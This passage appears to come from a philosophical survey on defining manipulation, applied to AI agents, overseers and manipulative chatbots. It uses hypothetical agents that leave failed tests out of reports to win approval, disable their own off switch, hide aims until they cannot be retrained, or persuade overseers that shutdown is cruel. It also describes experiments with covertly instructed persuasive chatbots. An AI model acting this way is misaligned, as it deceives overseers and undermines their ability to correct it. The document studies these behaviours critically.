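The third condition joins three rival accounts with "or". "Benefit" can mean benefit according to the agent's training objective, such as a higher reward. Kenton and colleagues include the benefit requirement to separate manipulation from error. If an agent says something false and gains nothing when people believe it, the agent has made a mistake. If the agent does gain, developers may be able to stop the behavior by changing what earns reward. The definition doesn't require intent, because researchers can't reliably tell what a language model intends, or whether it intends anything.

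The definition is very broad. It can cover a story that plays on readers' emotions, a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief, or a frightening picture of a smoker's lungs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but say that for safety purposes they would rather know about such behaviour even when it benefits people.

That makes sense for a detector, since a person can look into each alarm, but less sense for a training penalty. Suppose an agent refuses to release some payment software until the reviewer has read about the failed tests, and its reward depends on someone fixing the faults. The reviewer would rather go home, but she reads about the tests and fixes the faults. She responded to pressure from the agent, and her response benefited it. A penalty on everything that fits the definition would discourage this useful behaviour.

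The definition may also be too narrow. Carroll and colleagues point out that an agent's objective doesn't fully explain its behaviour. For example, a language model might learn to guilt-trip people by imitating characters in novels. If it then guilt-tripped a reviewer whose response didn't affect its reward, the second condition would fail, and the definition wouldn't count this as manipulation.

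In case C, the answer depends on what the reviewer was thinking. If she came to believe that nothing had failed, her belief was faulty, and her approval benefited the agent if approval earns reward. If she never considered that a test might have failed, it is harder to say which of the three causes applies.

A separate definition of deception in the same paper gives a clearer answer. Kenton and colleagues adapt it from the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who study animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. Searcy and Nowicki excluded withheld signals because people mostly call silence deceptive in cooperative situations, which most studies of animal signalling are not about. Kenton and colleagues include them because people want AI systems to cooperate with them. A test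 report that lists no failures normally means that there were none, and approving the software would be appropriate if that were true. Here a test did fail, so the omission is deceptive if approval earns reward, whatever the agent's reason for it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses a narrower definition, in which manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy and undermines the target's ability to deliberate. This presumably excludes jokes and smoking warnings. But "deliberately" makes the definition depend on intent again, so classifying case C requires knowing why the agent left out the failure.

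### Definitions built from four dimensions

Carroll and colleagues examine what each of their four dimensions of manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) would contribute to a definition. They find problems with all four and don't settle on a definition.

A system may have an incentive to influence people but never act on it, perhaps because it had too little training. An untrained system with random settings could, by extraordinary luck, behave very manipulatively. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. But a person might be unaware, for example, of how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and it isn't clear which of these matter.

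Assessing harm requires judging which changes are bad for people, which is often politically contentious. Harm is an especially doubtful guide to the treatment of overseers, because good oversight and good outcomes don't always occur together. Nayebi proves this with two constructed agents. One tells the overseer nothing, disables its own off switch and acts, and people end up better off. The other reports truthfully and waits for permission, but its overseer approves everything, and people end up worse off.

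Carroll and colleagues then test a strict definition that leaves out only intent. It defines manipulation as covert, harmful behaviour that the system had an incentive to perform. Their counterexample is a system that is still exploring, or trying out actions to see what earns reward. It might take a covert, harmful and rewarding action once but not do so consistently. The definition counts this as manipulation, although it looks more like an accident. Adding intent would solve the problem, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in AI systems.

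*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition that includes intent and omits harm, under which a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. This definition may also cover a tutoring system that decides the order of maths exercises, an example from Carroll and colleagues. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. If its influence counts as covert because few students know how it chooses the exercises, then good teaching software is manipulative under this definition. The definition could exempt influence that people have agreed to, as students might agree to learn maths, but it would then need an account of valid agreement.

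The two definitions can give different results for case C. The reviewer doesn't know that anything is missing, the agent has an incentive if approval earns reward, and faulty payment software could do real damage. The omission is therefore manipulation under the definition without intent, whatever the reason for it. Under the definition with intent, it is manipulation if the agent was trying to stay on the job, but not if it was only trying to be brief.

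### Comparing people with a baseline

Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual definition of harm, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Researchers can try to measure manipulation similarly, by comparing a person's beliefs or preferences with a baseline.

The simplest baseline is the person's starting point, so any significant change counts as manipulation. But people change without being manipulated, and many changes are good, as someone who reads the news should change some of their beliefs.

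A more promising baseline is how the person would have changed without the system. In 2022, Micah Carroll and co-authors tried to estimate these "natural shifts" for users of recommender systems. That year, Farquhar and colleagues proposed that designers identify a person's "delicate state", the parts of the person that a system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods. The designers specify how this state would develop naturally, and the system chooses its actions as if they could not affect the state.

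Carroll and colleagues observe that the design choices in both methods contain hidden value judgements. "Without the recommender" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Some users might also become more polarised if left alone, and it isn't obvious that a system should preserve that outcome. To use delicate states, designers have to decide which parts of a person a system may influence.

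That decision is particularly awkward for overseers because the agent's report is meant to change what the reviewer believes about the code. If her belief is part of the delicate state, the agent has no incentive to inform her, and if it isn't, the method doesn't stop the agent from misleading her.

A 2024 proposal by an alignment researcher applies the baseline idea directly to overseers. It compares what the overseer values, given how the AI behaves, with what she would value if the AI did nothing. It combines this with any power she loses:

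*manipulation = (1 + loss of power) ÷ similarity of values − 1*

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. If the overseer has lost no power and her values are the same as they would have been, the score is 1 ÷ 1 − 1, or 0. If she has lost no power but the similarity is 0.5, the score is 1 ÷ 0.5 − 1, or 1.

"Power" here means the degree to which events depend on a person's choices in a way that suits her values. In the proposal's example, a queen has power over her diet if her servants reliably bring the food she orders. If they ignore her orders and work out her favourite food from her body language, she has no power over it, even though she always gets what she likes. The formula needs the separate term for values because an AI might otherwise find that the best way to give someone power was to change what she wants.

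The proposal's author considers the formula certainly wrong. An AI that discusses the history of philosophy with its overseer may change her values in ways she welcomes, and the formula penalises this as heavily as brainwashing that changes them by the same amount. Doing nothing is also a strange baseline. If the AI did nothing, its owners might replace it with another AI, which might change their values. The original AI would then have a reason to make the same changes itself, to stay close to the baseline.

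The formula gives no clear answer in case C. The reviewer wants safe payment software both before and after she reads the report, so the similarity of her values is 1 and the score depends only on whether she has lost power. Approving the software no longer gets her what she wants, which looks like a loss of power. But if the agent had done nothing, there would have been no new software for her to approve or reject.

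### Informing and misleading by the same amount

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that some code is safe. The agent gives her the complete test record, she studies it, and her confidence rises to 90%. Later she reviews different code, again starting at 50%. This time the agent ran thirteen tests and one failed, but it shows her only the twelve passes. Her confidence again rises to 90%.

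The full record would have left her much less confident that the second piece of code was safe. The twelve passes alone raise the odds that it is safe from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. If the failure is 21 times as likely when the code is unsafe as when it is safe, including it would reduce the odds to 9:21, a probability of 30%.

| | Full evidence | Selected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before and after | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9 |
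| Change in confidence | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Confidence the full record supports | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Gap between that and her confidence | 0 | 0.6 |

The change in confidence is the same both times. A more sophisticated measure of distance wouldn't help if it still depended only on where her confidence starts and ends. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure suggested for calculating similarity in the 2024 formula, gives a similarity of about 0.69 in both cases. Distance alone therefore can't separate informing from manipulating. An agent that only avoided large changes would do best by writing reports that changed no one's opinion.

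If influence is manipulative when it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, hiding evidence can count as better than reporting it. Suppose the second piece of code is actually safe, and the test failed because of a fault in the testing equipment that nobody knew about at the time. The selected evidence has left the overseer 90% confident of a true conclusion, whereas the full record would have left her only 30% confident. Hiding the failure therefore made her beliefs more accurate than reporting it would have.

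Comparing her confidence with what the full record supports avoids this problem. The gap is 0 when the agent shows her everything and 0.6 when it hides the failure. By this measure, the omission in case C also counts as manipulation if the failed test would have made the reviewer less confident. However, it is hard to decide what the full record includes. An agent might produce thousands of pages of logs on a long job, and any report short enough to read has to leave most of them out, so somebody has to judge which omissions matter.

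More accurate beliefs can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a reviewer has to choose between two versions of a program. She thinks version A has an 80% chance of being safe and version B a 90% chance, so she plans to choose B. The evidence supports 50% for A and 70% for B. The agent gives her all the evidence about B and none about A. She correctly lowers her estimate for B to 70%, so she chooses A. Her estimate for B has become more accurate and her estimate for A hasn't changed, but she has switched to the worse version. An agent that received more reward when reviewers chose A could learn to do this regularly.

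A third test is whether the overseer would endorse the influence if somebody explained it to her. In case C, she would presumably object if she learned that the agent left out the failed test because reviewers send back reports that mention failures. She would probably also object, though perhaps less strongly, if the agent had left it out only to shorten the report by a sentence. But if the test concerned a feature she had already decided to remove, she might be glad of the shorter report.

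These verdicts seem right. The test also classes the maths tutor as non-manipulative, and probably the smoking warnings, since many smokers would approve of them. It fits *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, which defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings mainly to serve the objectives of the system or its designer instead of the user's "reflective interests". To identify manipulation, evaluators therefore have to consider the user's own goals as well as detect influence.

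Carroll and colleagues suggest a practical version for social media. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

However, whether a person approves of an influence may depend on when she is asked. Someone who has been successfully brainwashed will approve of her new convictions, so her approval afterwards is weak evidence that she wasn't manipulated. Asking beforehand avoids this problem but may also class education as manipulation, because people can't always see the value of an idea before they understand it.

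Explaining the influence to the overseer also influences her. If the AI gives the explanation, it can choose what to mention, and her endorsement becomes one more approval that the AI can try to win. If somebody else explains, that person must already know what the AI did and why. Of the three tests, endorsement seems to classify the cases best, but it is also the hardest to turn into something a program could calculate.

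### Is there an exact definition to find?

In 2026, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI argued that the search for an exact definition may be hopeless. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human desires are unsettled and changeable. People work out what they want over time, partly by talking to others, and even true information can change what they are trying to do.
2. A definition of manipulation therefore has to separate good ways of changing someone's desires, such as giving counsel, from bad ones.
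3. People intuitively draw this line by tracing actions back to somebody's will. If a man lies to his neighbour about what a switch does and she flips it, the action seems to come from his will and not from hers.
4. This intuition treats the will as a starting point with no causes of its own. But desires do have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and other people, so the intuition depends on a confused picture of free will.
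5. None of the replacements that alignment researchers have proposed draws the line satisfactorily either.

The researcher concludes that manipulation probably has no exact definition, or at least none that would help with alignment, and adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. A powerful AI might do the same, gradually changing a society's norms to suit its own goals while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

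The first four steps show at most that the everyday concept is confused, and an exact concept close to it could still exist. The researcher accepts that this happened in physics, where many intuitive ideas about objects roughly match exact ones. The conclusion therefore rests largely on the fifth step, a survey of attempts so far. Repeated failure is some evidence that no exact concept exists, but the researcher presents the conclusion only as a guess.

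The third step is also open to dispute. Many philosophers believe that people can act freely even though their choices have causes. On their view, counsel and manipulation could be different kinds of cause, so the distinction need not depend on a mistake about free will. Counsel, for example, might work by making someone more responsive to reasons. This doesn't produce an exact definition, because philosophers disagree about which causes count. Cohen's view that manipulation has many criteria and no clear boundary would also suggest that no exact definition exists.

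One reply to the argument is that deception, at least, can be defined while treating a person's preferences as fixed. An agent deceives its overseer if it gives her false or partial information that predictably leads her to false beliefs, and she then acts on them in a way that serves the agent's objective. This definition doesn't require an uncaused will or a distinction between good and bad changes of desire. It is close to the definition of deception that Kenton and colleagues use, and it covers case C if the reviewer concluded that nothing had failed. It may be good enough for routine reviews of an agent's work, but it doesn't cover the kind of influence the argument is mainly about, in which an AI changes what its overseer wants, for example by gradually persuading her that shutting down AI systems is cruel.

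Another reply is that people may be able to draw the line well enough by judgement. People use many concepts they can't define, and they could label examples of counsel and manipulation for an AI to learn from. Developers might start with narrow tasks on which almost everyone agrees, and train the system to do very little outside them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that someone other than the person the agent was talking to should judge its language, so that successful manipulation doesn't spoil the evaluation.

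This is probably the most practical option at present, but it has two weaknesses. First, the people labelling the examples may have different ideas of manipulation, and nobody can be sure what a system will learn from their conflicting labels. Second, if an AI can slowly change what people find acceptable, a separate judge's standards will eventually change too.

A third reply is that developers could build systems that don't optimise what people believe. Such a system would give an overseer relevant information but wouldn't choose that information to lead them to a particular conclusion. Developers would then have to define what the system is optimising, which may be easier than defining what counts as a bad influence on someone's mind.

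The objection is that explaining something well requires some interest in what the listener ends up believing. Someone explaining an unfamiliar result has to notice where the listener is confused and look for a clearer way to put it. An AI that ignored what its overseers came to believe might write reports that nobody could follow, leaving them as poorly informed as the overseers of an agent indifferent to shutdown.

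A possible compromise is to reward an agent for how well the reviewer understands the evidence, but not for what she decides. In case C, before approving the software, the reviewer might have to state how many tests failed, and the testing software could check her answer. The agent would earn more if she answered correctly, and nothing extra if she approved. Leaving out the failure would then lower its reward. This works only for questions that somebody thinks to ask and can check independently, and the agent might still avoid running a test that it expected to fail.

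## Whether manipulation must be hidden

The guilt trip in case A is completely open. If manipulation must be hidden, the man hasn't manipulated his friend, however guilty she feels. Many writers think it must be hidden, but they differ on whether that means hiding who is behind the influence, how it works or what it is for.

### Source, method and aim

An anonymous leaflet that argues for closing a road to traffic hides its source, but not its method or aim. A charity that signs its appeal and openly asks for money still hides its method if it chose the photograph because sad faces bring in more donations. A financial adviser who poses as neutral while earning commission hides an aim.

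The three test cases differ in the same way:

| | Source | Method | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, the guilt trip | Open | Open | Open |
| Case B, the news site | Hidden | Partly hidden: readers see the stories but not the ones the editors dropped | Hidden |
| Case C, the missing test | Open | Hidden: the reviewer doesn't know that anything is missing | Depends on why the agent left it out |

Security definitions focus on whether the source is hidden. In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as activities planned so that "any US Government responsibility for them is not evident to unauthorized persons" (quoted in Political Dictionary's *Plausible Deniability*). If the operation is uncovered, the government must still be able to plausibly deny responsibility. The operation itself need not be secret, so a rebel army could fight in full view as long as nobody could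 show who had armed it. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour likewise depends on false identities. But Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action*, which discusses work by the secrecy scholars Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, suggests that in practice much supposedly covert activity is hardly deniable at all.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, or more fully as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The method must be hidden, but the target may know who is responsible. On this view, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers,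 because it uses a bias they don't notice, whereas a nutrition label doesn't manipulate them.

Other philosophers think that manipulators must hide their aims. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, seems to require slightly less. In his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, manipulators use methods that "obscure and render deniable" their intentions towards the target. Iago satisfies both conditions, since he poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him.

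Alignment researchers have reason to worry about an AI system hiding a source, a method or an aim from its overseer. An agent that used a second account to praise its own code would hide a source. One that left out a failed test would hide a method, and one that behaved well only until nobody could retrain it would hide an aim. This may be why Carroll and colleagues' notion of covertness covers many kinds of unawareness.

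### Why hiding might be essential

People are subject to countless influences but don't constantly feel manipulated. Susser and colleagues say this is because people can usually notice these influences and allow for them. A car buyer who knows that a salesman earns commission can discount his enthusiasm. If she doesn't know, she can't, and she may feel manipulated when she later learns why she bought the car.

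The argument is that hidden influence undermines autonomy. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, they can't do that with an influence they can't see.

A hiddenness requirement would also help to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which Michael Klenk, who rejects the requirement, thinks is its main theoretical attraction. Suppose a man sees exactly how someone is influencing him. If he goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence, and if he goes along unwillingly, it begins to look like coercion. Manipulation then seems to have no place as a third category. Requiring it to be hidden would distinguish it from the other two, because persuaders and coercers normally act in the open; a robber, for example, has to make sure that his victim notices the gun.

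### Influence in plain sight

People call many open tactics manipulation, including guilt trips like the one in case A, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A child's nagging works only if the parent notices it, and teenagers who press a friend to smoke don't hide what they want. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) cites a study of "dark patterns", website designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. A user's remark, "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it", gave the study its title.

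Klenk collects several cases of this kind. In one, from Gorin, an employee is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. She relapses after a stressful event and loses the promotion. In another, a marketing expert in her late twenties starts to see advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

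Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville give an example set in the Second World War. American soldiers will fight only if they are all confident that nobody will desert. Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect, but don't expect those soldiers to believe it. White soldiers can't be sure that their black comrades disbelieve the promise, or that other white soldiers trust the black soldiers. Distrust grows until the army withdraws the African American units. The propaganda succeeds although the Americans know who is behind it and what it is for. Some of them are unsure what their comrades think, but they still recognize the enemy's influence.

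Noggle points out that a party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour often hides what it is doing, but it doesn't seem that the secrecy is what makes the tactic manipulative, or that announcing it openly would make it innocent.

These examples matter because some of them are central cases of manipulation in ordinary speech. Someone could still adopt a narrower technical definition for a particular purpose. A regulator of online advertising, for example, doesn't need a definition that covers nagging. But a definition that required hiddenness would also exclude the case of the woman who sees the baby advertisements, even though her complaint is about advertising. Allen Wood finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can be manipulated without being deceived. If manipulation had to be hidden by definition, he would be confused about what manipulation is, which is hard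 to believe.

### Hidden but innocent

Being hidden isn't enough to make an influence manipulative either. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists in an operation. The patient may never notice what the nurse does, although it affects him a great deal and the nurse isn't trying to hide it. Nobody would call this manipulation.

The full definition that Susser and colleagues give doesn't count the nurse's act as manipulation, since she doesn't intend to influence the patient's decisions or exploit any weakness in them. The case is harder if a frightened patient is about to refuse an injection, and the nurse asks about his holiday so that he stops thinking about the needle. She is then deliberately and covertly using the limits of his attention to affect what he does, which the definition probably counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues could accept that, because they allow that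 a greater benefit can justify manipulation, but many people would rather say that she was being kind and wasn't manipulating him at all.

Hidden aims are often innocent. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) observes that a customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why she is buying something hasn't manipulated him. A definition based on hidden aims therefore needs to specify which aims people ought to disclose.

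### What happens when the target notices

Klenk thinks it is a mistake to count influence as manipulation only while it stays hidden, because a target could then apparently end the manipulation by noticing it. Suppose a car salesman tries to play on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine her colleagues' faces. Whether she happens to notice what he is doing should not determine whether his conduct is manipulative. Klenk also worries that the requirement shifts responsibility to victims, since on this view they could have prevented the manipulation by paying more attention, and that it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

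The objection is weaker than the counterexamples. Deception also succeeds only if the victim is fooled, but this doesn't excuse failed deceivers, make their victims blameworthy or make laws against fraud pointless. Defenders can treat manipulation similarly by separating the attempt from the success. Susser and colleagues come close to this when they call "attempted covertness" central to manipulation but add that, strictly speaking, the manipulator has succeeded only if the target is unaware. On this view, the salesman attempted to manipulate the buyer but failed.

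They use the same idea to explain open guilt trips. They suspect that people who guilt-trip others openly are usually trying to hide their strategy and doing it badly. This is plausible for some guilt trips, such as when a parent sighs heavily and insists that nothing is wrong. It doesn't fit case A, where the man isn't trying to hide anything, so they would have to deny that he manipulates his friend.

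Bělohrad gives a different defense of the view that manipulation requires hidden aims. As Cohen reports his argument, the test is whether the manipulator could be fully explicit about her intentions and still succeed, not whether the target can see through her. Someone who says "I am about to lie to you" will not be believed. Cohen replies that some influences work even when the intentions behind them are explicit. Doctors can tell patients honestly that a pill is a placebo, with no active ingredient, and there is growing evidence that it still helps. But this is a doubtful example of manipulation, since a patient who knowingly takes a placebo seems to be cooperating in her own treatment. Case A is a better example, since the man is fully explicit and his friend gives in anyway.

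Bělohrad also reclassifies open "manipulation" as coercion, arguing that an influence people can see but can't resist must leave them no choice. Cohen's best counterexample is the drug company representative. According to Cohen, companies often choose attractive people to visit doctors and give them flattering attention. The doctors know why the representatives are there, but the visits still affect what they prescribe. This isn't coercion, because a doctor who prescribed the wrong drug after such a visit couldn't excuse herself by saying she had no choice. Like the doctor, the friend in case A could have refused.

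### Hidden or only deniable

Whitfield's answer to cases of open nagging and peer pressure is more promising because it requires less secrecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he argues that manipulators need only "plausible deniability" about their true intentions.

An intention can be deniable without being hidden. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, uses the well-known example of a driver who has run a red light and asks the police officer whether they can "take care of the ticket on the spot". A corrupt officer will understand this as a bribe offer. If the officer is honest, the driver can say that she only meant to pay the fine by card. Both may know what she meant, but the officer would struggle to prove it.

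Politicians use the same protection. Fus-Holmedal discusses the phrase "inner cities", which can suggest to some listeners that black and Latino communities are dangerous. A candidate accused of racism for using it can answer that he was describing hardship and offering help. His supporters can also deny the racist meaning, which lets them back him without thinking of themselves as racist. Whitfield's condition covers such speech well, even when most listeners fully understand what it implies.

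It can also cover many everyday guilt trips. A mother who sighs that she will be fine on her own at Christmas can say later that she was only stating a fact. But the Stanford entry doubts that people must be able to deny their intentions for nagging and peer pressure to work or to count as manipulation. A teenager who has asked for the same phone forty times can't plausibly deny wanting it. The man in case A has nothing to deny either, since he has stated his aim.

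So even the weakest of these requirements excludes some clear cases of manipulation. A more modest view is that hiding an influence makes it more manipulative but isn't necessary for manipulation. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, treat manipulation as a matter of degree and propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring it. Cohen's criteria treat lack of transparency similarly. On this view, case A would be more manipulative if the man had disguised his request as idle talk about last winter, which seems right.

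### Two experiments on what hiding does

The argument for a hiddenness requirement depends partly on the factual claim that people who see an influence can resist it. Kynnedy Simone Smith and colleagues tested something close to this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot on an everyday subject such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful view, for example by encouraging risky investments. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and false scarcity.

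About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others used an interface that warned them, after the chatbot's third reply, that the chatbot might be manipulative, and from then on labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click on a labelled reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might influence them and what hidden incentive it might serve. Everyone in both groups knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the disclosures revealed its method and aim, not the source.

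Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings moved an average of 15.30 points towards the chatbot's view among participants without disclosures and 3.30 points among those with them, which is 78% less.

This is good evidence that exposing an influence can weaken it. It doesn't show whether the warning, the named tactics or the revealed incentives had the most effect, because participants received them together. Participants could also notice the influence without resisting it. Those with disclosures thought much worse of the chatbot's ethics and intentions, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by less. They carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

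The interface also identified the tactics from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which real users don't have access to. When two people tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found what looks like the opposite result. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. For the next eight weeks, it was to do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot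 throughout and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The hidden arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is compatible with no effect, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the hidden arguments had a detectable effect, but it was only about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

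Much of the difference comes from how little hidden persuasion people received. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the participants in the hidden group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. When it did, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Low exposure explains only part of the difference, because even among people the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Timing may also have mattered, because participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas some had seen their last hidden argument weeks earlier.

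### Why the results are compatible

The two experiments made different comparisons:

| | Disclosure experiment | Eight-week experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What differed between the groups | Whether people saw disclosures | How open the persuasion was, and also its amount and timing |
| Hidden influence | A whole conversation on the subject | Occasional brief remarks, or none |
| Open influence | The same kind of conversation, with its tactics and incentives exposed | A whole conversation of undisguised argument |
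| Change with hidden influence | 15.30 points out of 100 | About 1 percentage point |
| Change with open influence | 3.30 points out of 100 | 21 percentage points |

"Open" also means something different in each experiment. In the first, an interface showed people that the chatbot was using tactics on them and might have a hidden motive, which gave them a reason to distrust it. In the second, the chatbot didn't hide that it was trying to persuade participants, and they could easily tell. Many changed their minds anyway, perhaps because they found its arguments good.

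The results suggest that hiding an attempt to persuade has two opposite effects. It can make a given conversation more persuasive, because people don't know to be on their guard. But to stay hidden, a chatbot has to keep its remarks short and wait for an opening, so it does far less persuading. Another part of the eight-week study fits this explanation. In the first month, the researchers gave the chatbot a similar instruction to favour social media, but paid participants to discuss the topic. Opinions moved about five times as far as they later did under the hidden arguments about basic income, though the comparison is rough because the topics differed. A better test would hold the conversation constant and vary only what people knew about it.

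Participants in the hidden group were slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it. If a company tried harder to persuade users, they would presumably notice more often.

These results don't settle what "manipulation" means, because the researchers decided in advance what the chatbots would do and then measured how well it worked. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can say that the disclosures turned it into a mostly failed attempt, while Klenk can say that the chatbot manipulated both groups but had less success with one of them. Both descriptions fit a fall from 15.30 points to 3.30. Similarly, a lie that nobody believes is still a lie, and an experiment showing that warnings help people spot lies wouldn't change the definition of lying.

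The findings matter more for deciding how to protect people. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot's hidden persuasion must appear in its replies, so outside auditors could look for it by repeating the same questions and checking whether the answers change. The small effect they found is less reassuring about overseers. A reviewer such as the one in case C reads a whole report on the question she has to decide, so the agent doesn't need to wait for a chance to influence her. She is more like the people who asked the first chatbot for advice, except that she has no interface that can read the agent's plan.

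## Whether manipulation must be intended

The simplest view is that manipulation must be intended, so Iago, who has a plan for Othello, is a manipulator, and someone who upsets a friend by accident is not. A manipulator might intend to influence someone, intend to do so by faulty means, such as inducing a false belief or excessive guilt, and know that she is doing this. Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions manipulation requires.

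In an example from Anne Barnhill, which Klenk repeats, Janice has booked a trip to New York City that her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike wants her to feel guilty, but he thinks extreme guilt is the right response to worrying one's parents so much. Barnhill and Klenk think he has manipulated her, but if a manipulator has to intend to lead someone astray, he hasn't, since he believes he is leading her to the right feeling.

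### Recklessness and self-deception

Marcia Baron's account fits Mike better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a manipulator need only aim to get the other person to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. Mike wanted the trip cancelled, and if he gave no thought to whether guilt was a fair way to settle the matter, his behavior may count as manipulation.

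Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their aim. Kate Manne's example of Joan supports this. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty, and in Manne's telling, that seems to be the gifts' purpose. Yet Joan doesn't consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty, and would presumably be hurt by the suggestion. Manne goes further and claims that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

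Someone who thinks that manipulation requires conscious intent can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives. A less drastic reply is that Joan has an intention she doesn't recognise. Her behaviour could be evidence of this. If her gifts grew when her relatives stopped calling and shrank when they visited every week, it would be hard to explain them as plain generosity. On this reading, the example shows only that manipulators can be wrong about their own intentions, not that they can manipulate without any.

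Young children are a harder case for the reply. A child may learn that sobbing at the bedroom door makes a parent stay, long before she can think about what the parent believes or feels. The encyclopedia entry raises a similar question about adults for whom manipulativeness has become a habit or part of their personality. It describes as counterintuitive the claim that such people can't act manipulatively, even if their age or condition makes them less to blame. A defender of the plain view could answer that parents who say a two-year-old is manipulating them are using the word loosely, as people do when they say it of a cat.

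### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's definition keeps the aim but changes what accompanies it. In his 2021 account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if two things are true:

1. He aims for the target to do, think or feel something, using some method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The typical manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons, although he need not be aware of this. He may still care whether the reasons exist. For example, a car salesman might sincerely believe that a car suits the buyer but still pick whichever sales pitch works best. Parents of small children and officials who design nudges often choose their methods in a similar way, so Klenk counts much of what they do as manipulation. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is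 wrong by definition and suspects it is often permissible.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who intends to communicate something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk's manipulator may similarly have no wish to mislead anyone. For example, a fraudster who sends a distressing message wants the money, and would be just as happy to get it with an honest message.

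Under this definition, whether case A is manipulation depends on why the man mentioned the hospital trips. If he would have brought up anything that made his friend feel bad enough to come, he was indifferent to whether he was showing her a reason. He was not indifferent if he mentioned the trips because he thinks they give her a reason to help, and would otherwise have kept quiet. This seems a sensible distinction, but the man himself may not know what he would have done.

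Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) calls it "indifference", because "careless" suggested someone lazy, and schemers like Iago plan with great care. Klenk also makes a larger change there, replacing the influencer's aim with the influence's function. For example, some websites let people subscribe with one click but make it very hard to cancel. The function of that design is to keep subscribers locked in, and Klenk thinks it can have this function even if no person or group intended it. On this view, manipulative influence can't be accidental, but nobody has to intend it.

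### Software that keeps whatever works

Suppose a social media company wants people to open its app more often. Its software writes many notifications, sends each to 10,000 users, and keeps the one that gets the most people to open the app. A plain count of new messages gets 8% of users to open the app. "People are talking about you" gets 19%, mostly because it makes people anxious. The software stores only the percentages and has no information about anxiety, and nobody at the company read the message before it went out.

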